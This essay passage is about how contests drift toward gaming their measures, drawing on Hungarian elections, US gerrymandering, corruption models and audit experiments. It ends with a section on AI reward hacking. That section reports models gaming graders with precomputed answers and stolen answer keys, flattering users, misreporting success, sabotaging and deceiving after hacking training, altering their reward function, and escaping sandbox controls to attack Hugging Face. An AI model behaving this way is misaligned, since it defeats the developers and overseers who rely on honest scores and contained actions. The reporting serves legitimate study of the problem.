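| 2018 | Fidesz | 49.3% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54.1% | 135 of 199 | 67.8% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 55.3% | 141 of 199 | 70.9% |

The old rules had already favoured the largest party, whose share of the seats in 2010 was about 15 percentage points higher than its share of the vote. The new rules mattered most in 2014, when Fidesz won less than half the vote but exactly the 133 seats it needed for another two-thirds majority. It would have fallen short without the rule on surplus votes. It also benefited because several opposition parties split the vote against it in constituencies that no longer had a second round.

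Besides shaping the electoral law, Fidesz filled the Constitutional Court and other offices with its own appointees, and the public broadcaster supported it. International observers described the 2022 election as well run but lacking a level playing field. Fidesz could influence what voters heard and how much their votes counted, but it still needed more votes than any rival in most constituencies.

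Fidesz lost the April 2026 election. Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz supporter, had built a new party, Tisza, and united most of the voters who wanted Orbán to go. According to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a briefing by a network of campaigners, Tisza won 55.3% of the vote against 36.7% for Fidesz. Fidesz won only 10 of the 106 constituencies, down from 87 in 2022, as Report.az's *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026) notes. Tisza won six more seats than Fidesz had in 2022, with nearly the same share of the vote.

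The rules had favoured the largest party, but Fidesz had held that position for so long that they were easy to mistake for rules that favoured Fidesz in particular. Some advantages were specific to Fidesz, such as the votes from neighbouring countries and the support of the public broadcaster. But the larger ones, from the single voting round and the surplus votes, went to Tisza as soon as it took the lead.

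This also determined how much of Orbán's system survived. With an ordinary majority, Magyar could have formed a government but not changed the constitution. bluewin's *Magyar's party wins two-thirds majority* (2026) points out that the Constitutional Court could then have blocked his reforms. With two-thirds of the seats, he could replace Orbán's appointees. Heitzer's *Ungarn* (2026) reports that within 100 days Magyar was using Orbán's own methods to dismantle the system and had driven loyalists, including the president, from office.

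Fidesz lost control in a single election after 16 years, but its electoral rules may remain in place. *Breaking the Spell* asks whether Tisza will reform these rules, which reward majorities, now that it has a majority itself. Tisza has an obvious reason to keep them, since it won 71% of the seats with 55% of the vote.

### Redistricting in the United States

In most American states, the legislature draws the districts that elect members of the House of Representatives. A party that controls a state can therefore draw these districts to its own advantage, a practice known as gerrymandering. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could not hear complaints that a map was unfair to a party. Federal courts could still consider complaints of racial discrimination, and state courts could apply their states' constitutions.

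Mapmakers have to choose between winning more seats and winning safer ones. Suppose a party expects 55% of the vote in a state with ten equal districts. If it spreads its voters evenly, it wins all ten with 55% in each, but loses all ten if its support falls by six points everywhere. It could instead pack its opponents into three districts, where it gets 34%, and have 64% in each of the other seven. It would then win seven seats, and would keep them after the same fall in support. When a party draws a map to win too many seats and loses seats as a result, American commentators call the map a "dummymander".

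States usually redraw their districts after each decade's census. In the summer of 2025, President Donald Trump urged Republican states to do so early, to protect the party's narrow majority in the House. Texas acted first, with a map designed to gain the party five seats. California's voters responded in November by approving a map designed to gain five for the Democrats.

A federal court blocked the Texas map as a probable racial gerrymander, but the Supreme Court allowed the state to use it and later let California use its map too. In Utah, a state judge imposed a map with a Democratic district around Salt Lake City. Virginia's voters approved a Democratic map in April 2026, and Brookings' *Will Virginia be the final mid-decade redistricting battle?* then reported that the new maps might add up to nine Republican seats and ten Democratic seats nationally.

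Two rulings upset that balance. Virginia's Supreme Court struck down the state's new map. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, the US Supreme Court weakened the Voting Rights Act's protection of majority-Black districts, and several southern states redrew their maps. By June, according to WTOP News' *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026), Republicans hoped to gain up to 16 seats from new maps in eight states, and Democrats hoped to gain up to six from new maps in two states. The US Supreme Court had also set aside an order that might have given Democrats a seat in New York.

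Neither party took every opportunity to redraw maps in its favour. Republicans in Kansas and Democrats in Illinois refused to take up redistricting. The state senates of Indiana, South Carolina and Maryland blocked maps that would have helped the party in control. These refusals don't fit a simple model in which contestants always seize an advantage, though some of the senators may have been worried about their party's seats.

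The new maps shifted the contest a few points toward Republicans but did not decide it. Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) reports that Kamala Harris, who lost the 2024 presidential election by 1.5 points nationally, carried 205 House districts under the old lines and would have carried 200 under the new ones. She would have needed a national lead of roughly 3.4 points to carry a majority. The law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos told Axios that the bias was "not remotely as bad" as that of the maps drawn after 2010.

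In November 2026, the Democrats won by far more than that, taking at least 257 of the 435 seats, their highest total since 2008 (Rakich, 2026, *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*). The table compares the seats each new map was meant to gain with the early results in those seats.

| State | Party the map favoured | Intended gain | Target seats won |
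|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Republican | 5 | 1 |
| Florida | Republican | 4 | At most 1 |
| Ohio | Republican | 2 | 0 |
| Alabama | Republican | 1 | 0 |
| North Carolina | Republican | 1 | 0 |
| Tennessee | Republican | 1 | 1 |
| Louisiana | Republican | 1 | December runoff |
| Missouri | Republican | 1 | Courts blocked the map |
| California | Democratic | 5 | 5 |
| Utah | Democratic | 1 | 1 |

Nichols (2026), in *The fatal assumption behind Republicans' redistricting strategy*, counted only two Republican gains among the seats the party had planned to take. One was Tennessee's redrawn ninth district. Trump had won it by 21 points, but the Republican candidate won it by just over one, according to Hunt (2026), in *Republican gerrymandering worked pretty well in Texas and Florida*.

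The mapmakers had themselves relied on an imperfect measure, the 2024 vote. Boston 25 News' *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work* reports that Trump would have won more than 54% of that vote in all but one of the target districts. In Texas, the mapmakers assumed that Latino voters who had moved towards Trump in 2024 would stay with the Republicans. Many did not, and the party lost one of its own seats in the Rio Grande Valley and failed to win the two next to it.

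The new maps may still have helped the Republicans, since a map that misses its target can save seats that the old lines would have lost in such a bad year. Rakich compared the results with the 2024 maps and estimated that Republicans won several more seats than they would have without redistricting. Before the vote, the political scientist Kosuke Imai told Cameron (2026), in *Why Republican redistricting flopped*, that the party would do worse without the new maps.

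A New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026) found that redistricting had backfired on Republicans only in North Carolina, and only barely. Hunt thought it might also have backfired in Ohio. Such estimates depend on how people would have voted in districts that no longer exist, with different candidates and campaigns, so a difference of one or two seats between them isn't surprising.

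In North Carolina, Republicans moved some of their voters out of the third district to help them take the first. They lost both, the third by fewer than 300 votes. RedState's *The 'Dummymanders Hurt Republicans' Narrative Takes Another Hit* (2026) quotes Rakich's calculation that Republicans would have won 10 of the state's 14 seats if the Democrats' lead had been five points smaller in every race. Democrats would still have won the national vote by about nine points, so the map would have protected Republicans in a bad year, though not in one as exceptional as this.

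The states' ruling parties controlled the district lines but not the courts, the response of other states or the size of the swing against them, and they lost the House. They keep some of their control, because North Carolina is due to use the same map in 2028 and 2030. But in Texas, Democrats won the governorship and the state House, so Republicans can no longer redraw the districts on their own.

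It is unclear whether the contest over maps will continue. Maryland's voters approved a constitutional amendment that makes it easier for their Democratic legislature to redraw districts, and New York's Democrats have taken a first step towards a new map. But in *What Democrats' Sweeping Midterm Wins Could Mean for the Redistricting Battle* (Lee, 2026), the political scientist Mark Jones said he did not expect another race like the one in 2025. He said that Republicans had already done almost everything they could and that Democrats no longer felt the same urgency.

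## When the drift feeds on itself and what stops it

Viktor Orbán's party and the American mapmakers improved their chances of winning again, but voters could still remove them. A contest is harder to correct when gaming it becomes safer or more profitable as more contestants do it. The drift can then continue after the original pressure is gone.

### A tipping point for gaming

A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows how this could happen. Gaming gains a contestant *g* and costs her *L* if somebody catches her. Her honest colleagues are the people most likely to notice, so the chance that somebody catches her is *d*(1 − *x*). Here *x* is the share of contestants already gaming, and *d* is the chance when nobody else does. Gaming spreads when the gain exceeds the expected penalty:

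*g* > *d*(1 − *x*)*L*

The two are equal at the tipping point:

tipping point = 1 − *g*/(*dL*)

If *g* is 2, *L* is 10 and *d* is 0.5, the tipping point is 60%. When 30% of contestants are gaming, the expected penalty of 3.5 exceeds the gain of 2, so gaming dies out. At 70%, the expected penalty falls to 1.5, and the remaining honest contestants gain by joining in.

If the organiser cuts the inspection budget and *d* falls by half, to 0.25, the tipping point drops to 20%. A contest with 30% gaming, which had been recovering, then starts to get worse. If she restores the old budget after gaming has reached 70%, it continues to spread, because 70% is above even the old tipping point. To reverse the trend then, she would have to raise *d* above 0.67. At 90%, no level of *d* would be enough, and with *d* back at 0.5 she would have to raise the penalty from 10 to more than 40.

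These results depend on detection weakening as gaming spreads. If the chance of being caught stayed at 0.5 however many people gamed, the expected penalty would always be 5 and gaming would never be worthwhile. Even a constant chance of 0.25 would give an expected penalty of 2.5, which is still enough to deter gaming, so neither case has a tipping point. Random inspections by outsiders can therefore make a large difference without catching many people. If they add 10 percentage points to every gamer's chance of being caught, the tipping point rises from 60% to 80%. If they add more than 20 points, gaming is not worthwhile even when everyone else does it.

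The model also treats the gain from gaming as constant. In a ranking with few prizes, an honest contestant may still win if few of her rivals game, but she may have no chance once most of them do. The gain would then rise with *x*, and the contest could tip even if detection stayed the same.

### Why corruption can outlast its cause

Economists have used this kind of feedback to explain corruption among officials. In the model in *How corruption may corrupt* (Andvig and Moene, 1990), an official risks less by taking bribes when more of his colleagues take them, because corrupt colleagues will accept a bribe to keep quiet. The same office can therefore settle at a low or a high level of corruption. This would explain why corruption differs so much between places and changes so slowly within each, without appealing to national character. But other lasting differences, such as the quality of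 the courts, could produce the same pattern.

Detection can also weaken because inspectors have too much to do. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) describes a model of crime by Raaj Sah in which the police budget hardly grows as crime increases, so each new criminal makes the others a little less likely to be caught. People learn this slowly, by watching what happens to neighbours who commit crimes.

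Tirole's own model reaches a similar result in a different way. Customers hire workers for jobs that require trust but know only part of each worker's past. Some workers never cheat, some always do, and the rest are opportunists who stay honest only if a clean record will bring them better work.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose that 40% of workers are always honest, 10% always cheat and 50% are opportunists. Each year one worker in ten leaves and is replaced. If a worker has cheated before, a customer has a 50% chance of finding out. If all the opportunists behave honestly, a worker with a clean record will be honest 94% of the time. If they all cheat, the figure falls to 55%, so a clean record is worth much less and the opportunists have little reason to keep one.

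Suppose also that customers offer the better jobs only to workers they are at least 80% sure of. If a sudden temptation leads every opportunist to cheat for one year, their records are tainted and they keep cheating. Even if every opportunist who arrived later were honest, customers would not be 80% sure of a worker with a clean record until the eighth year. A newcomer therefore faces seven years of distrust, whatever he does. If he can gain more by cheating during those years than he would lose in later trust, he cheats too, and the workers who arrive after him face the same suspicion. Corruption then continues after everyone involved in the first bad year has left.

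A short crackdown fails for the same reason, since one honest year is not enough to restore trust. Tirole offers this as an example, not a general law. The result depends on customers being unable to tell newcomers from workers who were there in the bad year, because otherwise they would have no reason to hold that year against the newcomers.

Tirole (1996) explains a group's reputation by its history rather than by the existence of several equilibria. Two research fields with the same rules might therefore reward different things because one of them once had a wave of fraud. If hiring committees in that field discount every long publication list, an honest researcher gets less credit for her work and has less reason to do it carefully.

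### Five conditions and the brakes on them

The models and the cases suggest five conditions under which drift strengthens itself. Each has a brake that acts on it.

| Condition | How it strengthens drift | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Winners choose or pay the scorer | Strict scorers lose work | Somebody else assigns and pays the scorer |
| Winners train and promote their successors | Newcomers learn the methods that won | Outsiders make some of the appointments, and penalties reach senior people |
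| Detection weakens as gaming spreads | Fewer honest colleagues remain, and inspectors fall behind | Outsiders inspect at random, at a rate that does not fall as gaming spreads |
| People who serve the purpose leave | Those who remain object less | Milder competition, and secure posts for people who do good work |
| Failure of the purpose shows late | Gamers collect the reward before anyone sees the harm | Early checks on results, and pay that depends on later ones |

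Researchers have used experiments and public lotteries to test remedies for two of the conditions, the choice of scorer and weak detection. The evidence for the other three comes mainly from models and individual cases.

Tirole gives three reasons why corrupt officials might prefer corrupt subordinates and successors. They can demand a share of a subordinate's bribes, they need not fear that the subordinate will report them, and a successor who performs badly will not make them look worse by comparison. Honest people would then find it hard to rise, so Tirole suggests that an anti-corruption campaign should target senior officials. He gives no data to support this argument, and the promotions at Wells Fargo are consistent with it but do not test it.

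There is even less direct evidence that drift drives out people who care about the purpose. The limit on drift in Braganza's simulations depends on motivation, so a contest that lost these people would presumably drift further, but he did not test this. Researchers who leave a field in disgust are also hard to count, because people leave research for many reasons.

When failure comes late, the people responsible can escape the penalty. A rating agency collects its fee years before the borrower defaults, and by then the analyst may have changed jobs. If a gamer has an even chance of leaving before anyone discovers the harm, the expected penalty falls by half. In the tipping model, this lowers the threshold from 60% to 20%, just as halving *d* does. This is only arithmetic, and we would need to compare similar contests with short and long delays to learn how much delay matters in practice.

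### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of what happens when contestants stop choosing their scorer comes from Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The system had safeguards on paper: audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

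These safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors had evidently skipped some measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

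The two-year experiment covered 473 plants, of which 233 came under new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from technical colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

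Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But some false reporting remained. At the plants under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still lay just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

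Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the payments for accuracy began, which suggests that these had a separate effect, although the researchers did not randomise the timing of the payments. The changes probably also depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring auditors work despite the checks. Without the checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

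The plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. Most of the drop in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. Honest scores mattered because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

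The experiment is strong evidence that how the scorer is chosen and paid affects both the score and how well the purpose is served. It does not show that false reporting had been growing before it began. Two years may also have been too short for plants to find ways to influence auditors they had not chosen, or the engineers who checked those auditors.

### Random audits in Brazil

In 2003, Brazil's federal comptroller began picking municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Between 10 and 15 auditors spent one or two weeks in each municipality, examining accounts and checking whether builders had finished the schools and clinics it had paid for. By February 2015, the comptroller had audited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once.

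Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used the repeated lotteries to measure the effect of an audit. They took the municipalities drawn in later lotteries and compared those that had been audited before with those facing their first audit. Because chance decided which municipalities had been audited before, the comparison is close to an experiment. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities. The earlier audits also made later legal action, such as a police operation or the conviction of a mayor, 20% more likely.

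An old audit does not make the next one more likely, so its deterrent effect on mayors needs explaining. Avis and colleagues suggest that mayors had to guess their risk of being audited, because the number of lotteries varied from one to seven a year, and that they raised their estimate after an audit. Audits elsewhere had a similar effect. In places with local media, an additional audit of a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5%. After police arrested the mayor of Satubinha in 2010, following an audit, a political blog claimed that the mayor of nearby São Bento had left town.

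The study supports one part of the tipping model by showing that what people learn about the risk of detection spreads from place to place and changes how they behave. A lottery also keeps working however many mayors steal, unlike a system that relies on honest colleagues to report them. However, the study does not show that ordinary detection weakens as corruption spreads, which the model assumes. The growing gap between suspicious scientific papers and retractions fits that assumption, but it could also mean that journals were always slow to retract.

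The effect was modest. In a sample of audit reports, local officials had diverted about 30% of the money examined, so an 8% reduction left most of the corruption in place. The audits had no measurable effect on mismanagement, such as badly stored medicine or incomplete paperwork, perhaps because fear of prosecution does little to make officials competent. Avis and colleagues also review an experiment in Indonesian villages, where 24% of the reported spending on a public works project was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced the missing share by only eight percentage points.

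Audits can also lose their effect. In Puerto Rico, reports published just before an election briefly reduced corruption, but later audits found that the improvement had faded. The effect lasted longer in Brazil, perhaps because mayors could not predict when an audit would come. Using a model of how mayors respond to voters and courts, Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of legal consequences explains 72% of the reduction in corruption in Brazil. So the lottery would presumably have achieved much less if the mayors had controlled the police and the courts.

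Neither study found that replacing people accounted for much of the improvement. In Gujarat, the same firms changed their reports when the rules changed, and in Brazil, the election of better mayors explained little of the improvement. This suggests that people who have learned to game a contest can stop within a year or two, which is encouraging for anyone trying to reform one. But the auditors and mayors presumably knew they were cheating, unlike teachers who sincerely believe in drill.

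### The proxy treadmill

An organiser who discovers gaming often adds another measure. In colonial Hanoi, the French government paid residents to kill rats and asked for the tails as proof. People soon noticed live rats without tails, which the catchers had presumably released to breed, and some residents set up rat farms. Asking for whole rats would have stopped the catchers from releasing them, but the farms would have continued.

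John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that such cases have a common cause. Any use of an imperfect measure to reward or select creates a pressure that tends to make the measure a worse guide to the goal. They call the result proxy failure. Their examples range from economics to ecology, and they stress that the failure is often only partial.

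Braganza, one of the four authors, describes a cycle called the *proxy treadmill* in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). A second measure can protect something that the first has damaged, but if contestants then neglect a third thing, the organiser tends to add a measure for that too. Measurement systems therefore become more complicated over time. Wells Fargo went through a few steps of this cycle when its bankers gamed its quality checks as well as its sales targets.

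Braganza thinks combining measures almost always helps, especially if they cover different aspects of the goal. But measures take time and money away from the work itself. He recalls his father, who worked in a hospital and watched the share of administrative staff grow at the expense of medical staff. A hospital could in principle stop every known form of gaming and still treat fewer patients than before, because its doctors spend more time on paperwork.

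Gaming in a contest may stop growing once it harms contestants more than it helps them, as may have happened with peacocks' tails. According to one theory, peahens preferred males with larger tails, which may at first have been a sign of fitness, and tails grew until they harmed the males' survival more than they helped them mate. Gaming can still be very wasteful when it reaches this limit, just as a peacock's tail is still very large.

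Market competition also limits proxy failure inside firms, because firms with bad internal measures can lose customers. But Braganza cautions that profit is itself only a proxy for welfare. A firm can increase its profit by polluting, and competition will not correct this unless something like a carbon tax makes polluting expensive.

The audit market in Gujarat shows that competition can make a measure worse. Auditors competed on price, and the cheapest way to produce a favourable report was to leave out the measurements. Customers with high emissions did not object, because they wanted a certificate of compliance more than an accurate report. Competition therefore protects the purpose only if customers want it and can tell whether they are getting it. Even then, competition puts pressure on the firm as a whole rather than on each worker. Tirole points out that car buyers do not know who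 built their car, so workers have a reason to build it well only if their employer can identify and dismiss those who do not.

In one of the 20 commentaries the journal published on the article by John and colleagues, a critic objects that universities have gone well beyond the kind of failure the article describes. Different players, in the critic's view, make each other's measures worse, and outsiders make money from the result. The trade in scientific papers is an example. A researcher wants a longer list of publications, a publisher may want more articles, and a paper mill supplies both. Adding a measure for the researcher would do little about the publisher or the mill. The critic also describes measures that destroy the goal, which is worse than the partial failure that John and colleagues consider common, and calls for systems designed around how academics actually behave.

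Braganza cites the historian Jerry Muller, who argues that organisers should at some point resist the urge to measure and control more. This would mean using fewer measures, reducing competition and relying more on people's own motivation to do their job well. The advice suits a hospital whose doctors still care most about treating patients. It would have been much riskier in Gujarat, where auditors who were largely left alone had stopped measuring.

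## How AI systems learn to serve the grader

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its attempts at a task and making the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. It works as a repeated contest between behaviours of one system instead of between people or firms. For example, a developer who wants working code gives the system a programming problem, lets it make several attempts and runs a set of tests on each. Passing the tests is the measure, and the program that runs them is the *grader*. Reward hacking here means passing the tests without solving the problem.

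### Training as a contest between behaviours

Suppose a system can approach programming problems in two ways. Honest work solves 30% of them and scores 0.3 on average. A hack that makes the tests report success always scores 1. The system tries the hack in 1% of its attempts at first. Each training update then multiplies the odds of hacking by e^0.7, or about 2, where the exponent is the difference between the two average scores.

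| Updates | Share of attempts that hack | Average score | Share of attempts that solve the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.31 | 30% |
| 5 | 25% | 0.48 | 22% |
| 7 | 58% | 0.70 | 13% |
| 10 | 92% | 0.94 | 2% |

After ten updates, the average score has tripled, but the system solves less than a tenth as many problems as it did at the start. A developer who looks only at the score sees rapid progress. The hack spreads in the same way as careless methods do in Smaldino and McElreath's model of laboratories. It can spread without the system aiming at a high score or recognising the hack as cheating.

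Hacking spreads faster when honest attempts score poorly. If honest attempts scored 0.9, ten updates would raise hacking only from 1% to about 3%. On impossible tasks, where honest attempts score zero, ten updates would raise it to more than 99%. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If every honest attempt at an impossible task fails and one hack succeeds, only the hack is reinforced.

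A better grader can slow or reverse this process. If it gave zero to half of all hacks, hacking would reach only 7% after ten updates, and if it caught more than 70% of them, hacking would become less common. A hack that the system never tries cannot spread. This protects weak systems more than strong ones, because a more capable system will stumble on hacks that a weaker one could not carry out.

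Developers often subtract a penalty from the score when a system moves away from its original behaviour. In the example, the odds of hacking then settle at their starting value multiplied by e^(0.7/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. Hacking levels off at 25% if β is 0.2, but at 92% if β is 0.1. Intrinsic motivation similarly stopped the drift partway in Braganza's simulations. But the penalty applies whether or not a change in behaviour serves the purpose, so it also holds back useful learning.

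### How often AI systems game their graders

Gao and co-authors' 2022 study of automated scorers was an early measurement of this kind of failure. The researchers used a large scorer in place of human judgement and trained smaller scorers to imitate it. When they optimised a language model's answers against a small scorer, that scorer's marks kept rising, but the large scorer's marks rose at first and then fell, which can happen when a measure has thick-tailed errors. The language model had only found answers that the small scorer overrated. Newer systems write and run programs, so they can also interfere with the grader.

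METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, published early counts of reward hacking by o3, a model from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Kokotajlo (2025), in *METR's Observations of Reward Hacking in Recent Frontier Models*, gives the counts behind these rates as 8 of 1,087 runs on HCAST and 39 of 128 on RE-Bench.

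One RE-Bench task accounts for 21 of the 39 cases. The task was to make a program faster, and in all 21 runs o3 computed the answer in advance and stored it, so the program only seemed fast. Without that task, the rate on RE-Bench would have been 17%. On another task, o3 found the correct answer that the grader had already calculated and returned it as its own. METR suggests that hacking was more common on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function there, although the tasks may also have been harder.

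The true rates of hacking may be considerably higher. METR found cases by inspecting suspiciously high scores or by having another model read the runs. When it tried both methods on an older model, both found the same two cases, but inspecting scores missed two others and the model's reading missed one. It was also hard to decide what to count. In many runs of one task, o3 tried to read an answer file that did not exist, and METR counted these runs as hacking. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the behaviour, because the models disavowed such methods when METR asked about them.

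Newer systems have hacked even more often on some tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects recent results for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. In early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a coding benchmark. In June, the software company Cursor judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known answer in 63% of its successful solutions on another benchmark, which inflates its published score. Such behaviour also occurs outside tests. The research organisation Transluce found severe cases, such as false claims of success, in nearly 2% of the records it examined of people's real coding sessions.

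These figures do not form a trend, because the tasks and definitions differ. Studies that compared several models on the same tasks disagree about whether more capable models hack more. Cursor's study and the ImpossibleBench paper each found that they generally do, with one model family as an exception, while a third study found the opposite. Rogero also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that did not hack standard tasks sometimes hacked harder versions. That fits the example above, because honest work scores lower on a hard task, which gives the hack a larger advantage. It may also explain why the studies disagree, since a more capable model can find more hacks but can also complete more tasks without them.

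### When the developer changes the grader

In these cases the developer kept the same grader and the system learned to exploit it. A developer can also cause drift by changing what the grader rewards. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that led it to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. It said that several changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, had together caused this behaviour. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

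Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. The episode resembles the bond market, where the borrower pays for the rating, because the people the model flattered were also scoring it. But OpenAI, not the model, had given users' approval more influence, because it seemed a reasonable guide to whether an answer was helpful.

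Such a change can strengthen itself. Early in 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. According to OpenAI's explanation, which Rogero summarises, the company had trained an automated scorer to reward a "Nerdy" personality, and the scorer happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. The models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to train new models, passing the preference from one generation to the next. A slight preference for confident answers is harder to notice than talk of goblins, and could have spread in the same way undetected.

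### Whether hacking stays local

If a system learns only a particular hack, the developer can repair the test and retrain the system. The damage is much greater if learning to hack changes how the system behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that this can happen. They told a model about several hacks, either in its instructions or through synthetic documents that resembled ordinary articles. They then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training in which those hacks worked. Once the model had learned to hack, it also misbehaved in tests unrelated to programming. The misbehaviour included deception and sabotage of safety research, according to Rogero. Training on human feedback then removed the misbehaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

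Outsiders could not check this result directly because Anthropic had not released the model or the tasks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) therefore repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. When the instructions described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four learned to hack under most settings. When the models knew of the hacks only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, two of the four learned to use them.

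Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The institute averaged the rate of misaligned answers over six tests. Among the runs that learned to hack from the documents alone, this average ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. In the run with the highest average, the model framed a colleague 65% of the time in one test but averaged only about 2.4% on the other five. The largest model hardly changed when the instructions described the hacks, and it became significantly better behaved in further runs that combined the instructions with the documents.

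Golechha and colleagues also found that reading the documents made two of the models misbehave more even before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and co-authors had seen no such effect. Some of the misbehaviour in these experiments may therefore come from reading about hacking rather than from the rewards. To isolate the effect of the rewards, the institute trained comparison models on the same tasks with the hacks disabled. One model that had learned to hack from the documents was clearly worse than its comparison model. The difference was less clear for the model with the highest scores, because its comparison model had drifted too.

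The replication makes it doubtful that hacking generally gives a system something like a bad character. A system might instead learn to do whatever it expects a grader to reward, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. This differs from reward hacking. A system can skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about graders, and a reward-seeker will behave well if it expects good behaviour to score highly.

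Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, devised a test for this tendency at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They wrote synthetic documents according to which graders reward one style of programming while OpenAI's leadership prefers another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They then asked both copies to write programs and calculated:

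grader gap = rate of style *f* when the grader prefers *f* − rate of style *f* when the leadership prefers *f*

If the first copy used the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. Documents about a style might make any model use it more, but the reversal would cancel out that effect because it would be about the same in both copies.

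Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of a training run. The grader gap grew from the early versions to the late ones, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, stayed near zero. The same pattern appeared in one test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found it could not finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it had learned that graders reward honesty or completed tasks, but this made little difference for the early version.

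As a check on the method, a model that Redwood Research had trained to hack showed a gap of 86 points on one programming style, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The o3 versions came from a run without safety training, so the experiment does not show how the released o3 would have behaved. But it suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning for capability can teach a model to follow the grader against its developers' wishes.

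Anthropic's next experiment, in August 2026, supports the same conclusion. Anthropic trained a model the size of its large Opus models on 80 environments that it had used in real training and knew to be hackable. The model learned to hack, and in simulated security tests it attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It was also willing to alter its own reward function. When there was no clear grader and no misbehaviour that would score highly, it appeared to behave as its developers intended. Anthropic found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research or interest in rewards beyond the current task.

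Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. This is good evidence that the training caused the attacks, although the comparison alone cannot separate the effect of hacking from the effect of so much reinforcement learning. Anthropic thinks training could plausibly produce a model like this if a developer made little effort to prevent hacking. Because the model behaved well when there was no grader, ordinary safety tests of its conduct would have given little sign of the problem.

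### What the agents sought in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking skills. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents at once. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model. Roughly 1,200 agents got around the controls meant to keep them apart and off the internet, and some tried to disguise their methods from the grader. About 700 joined the attack.

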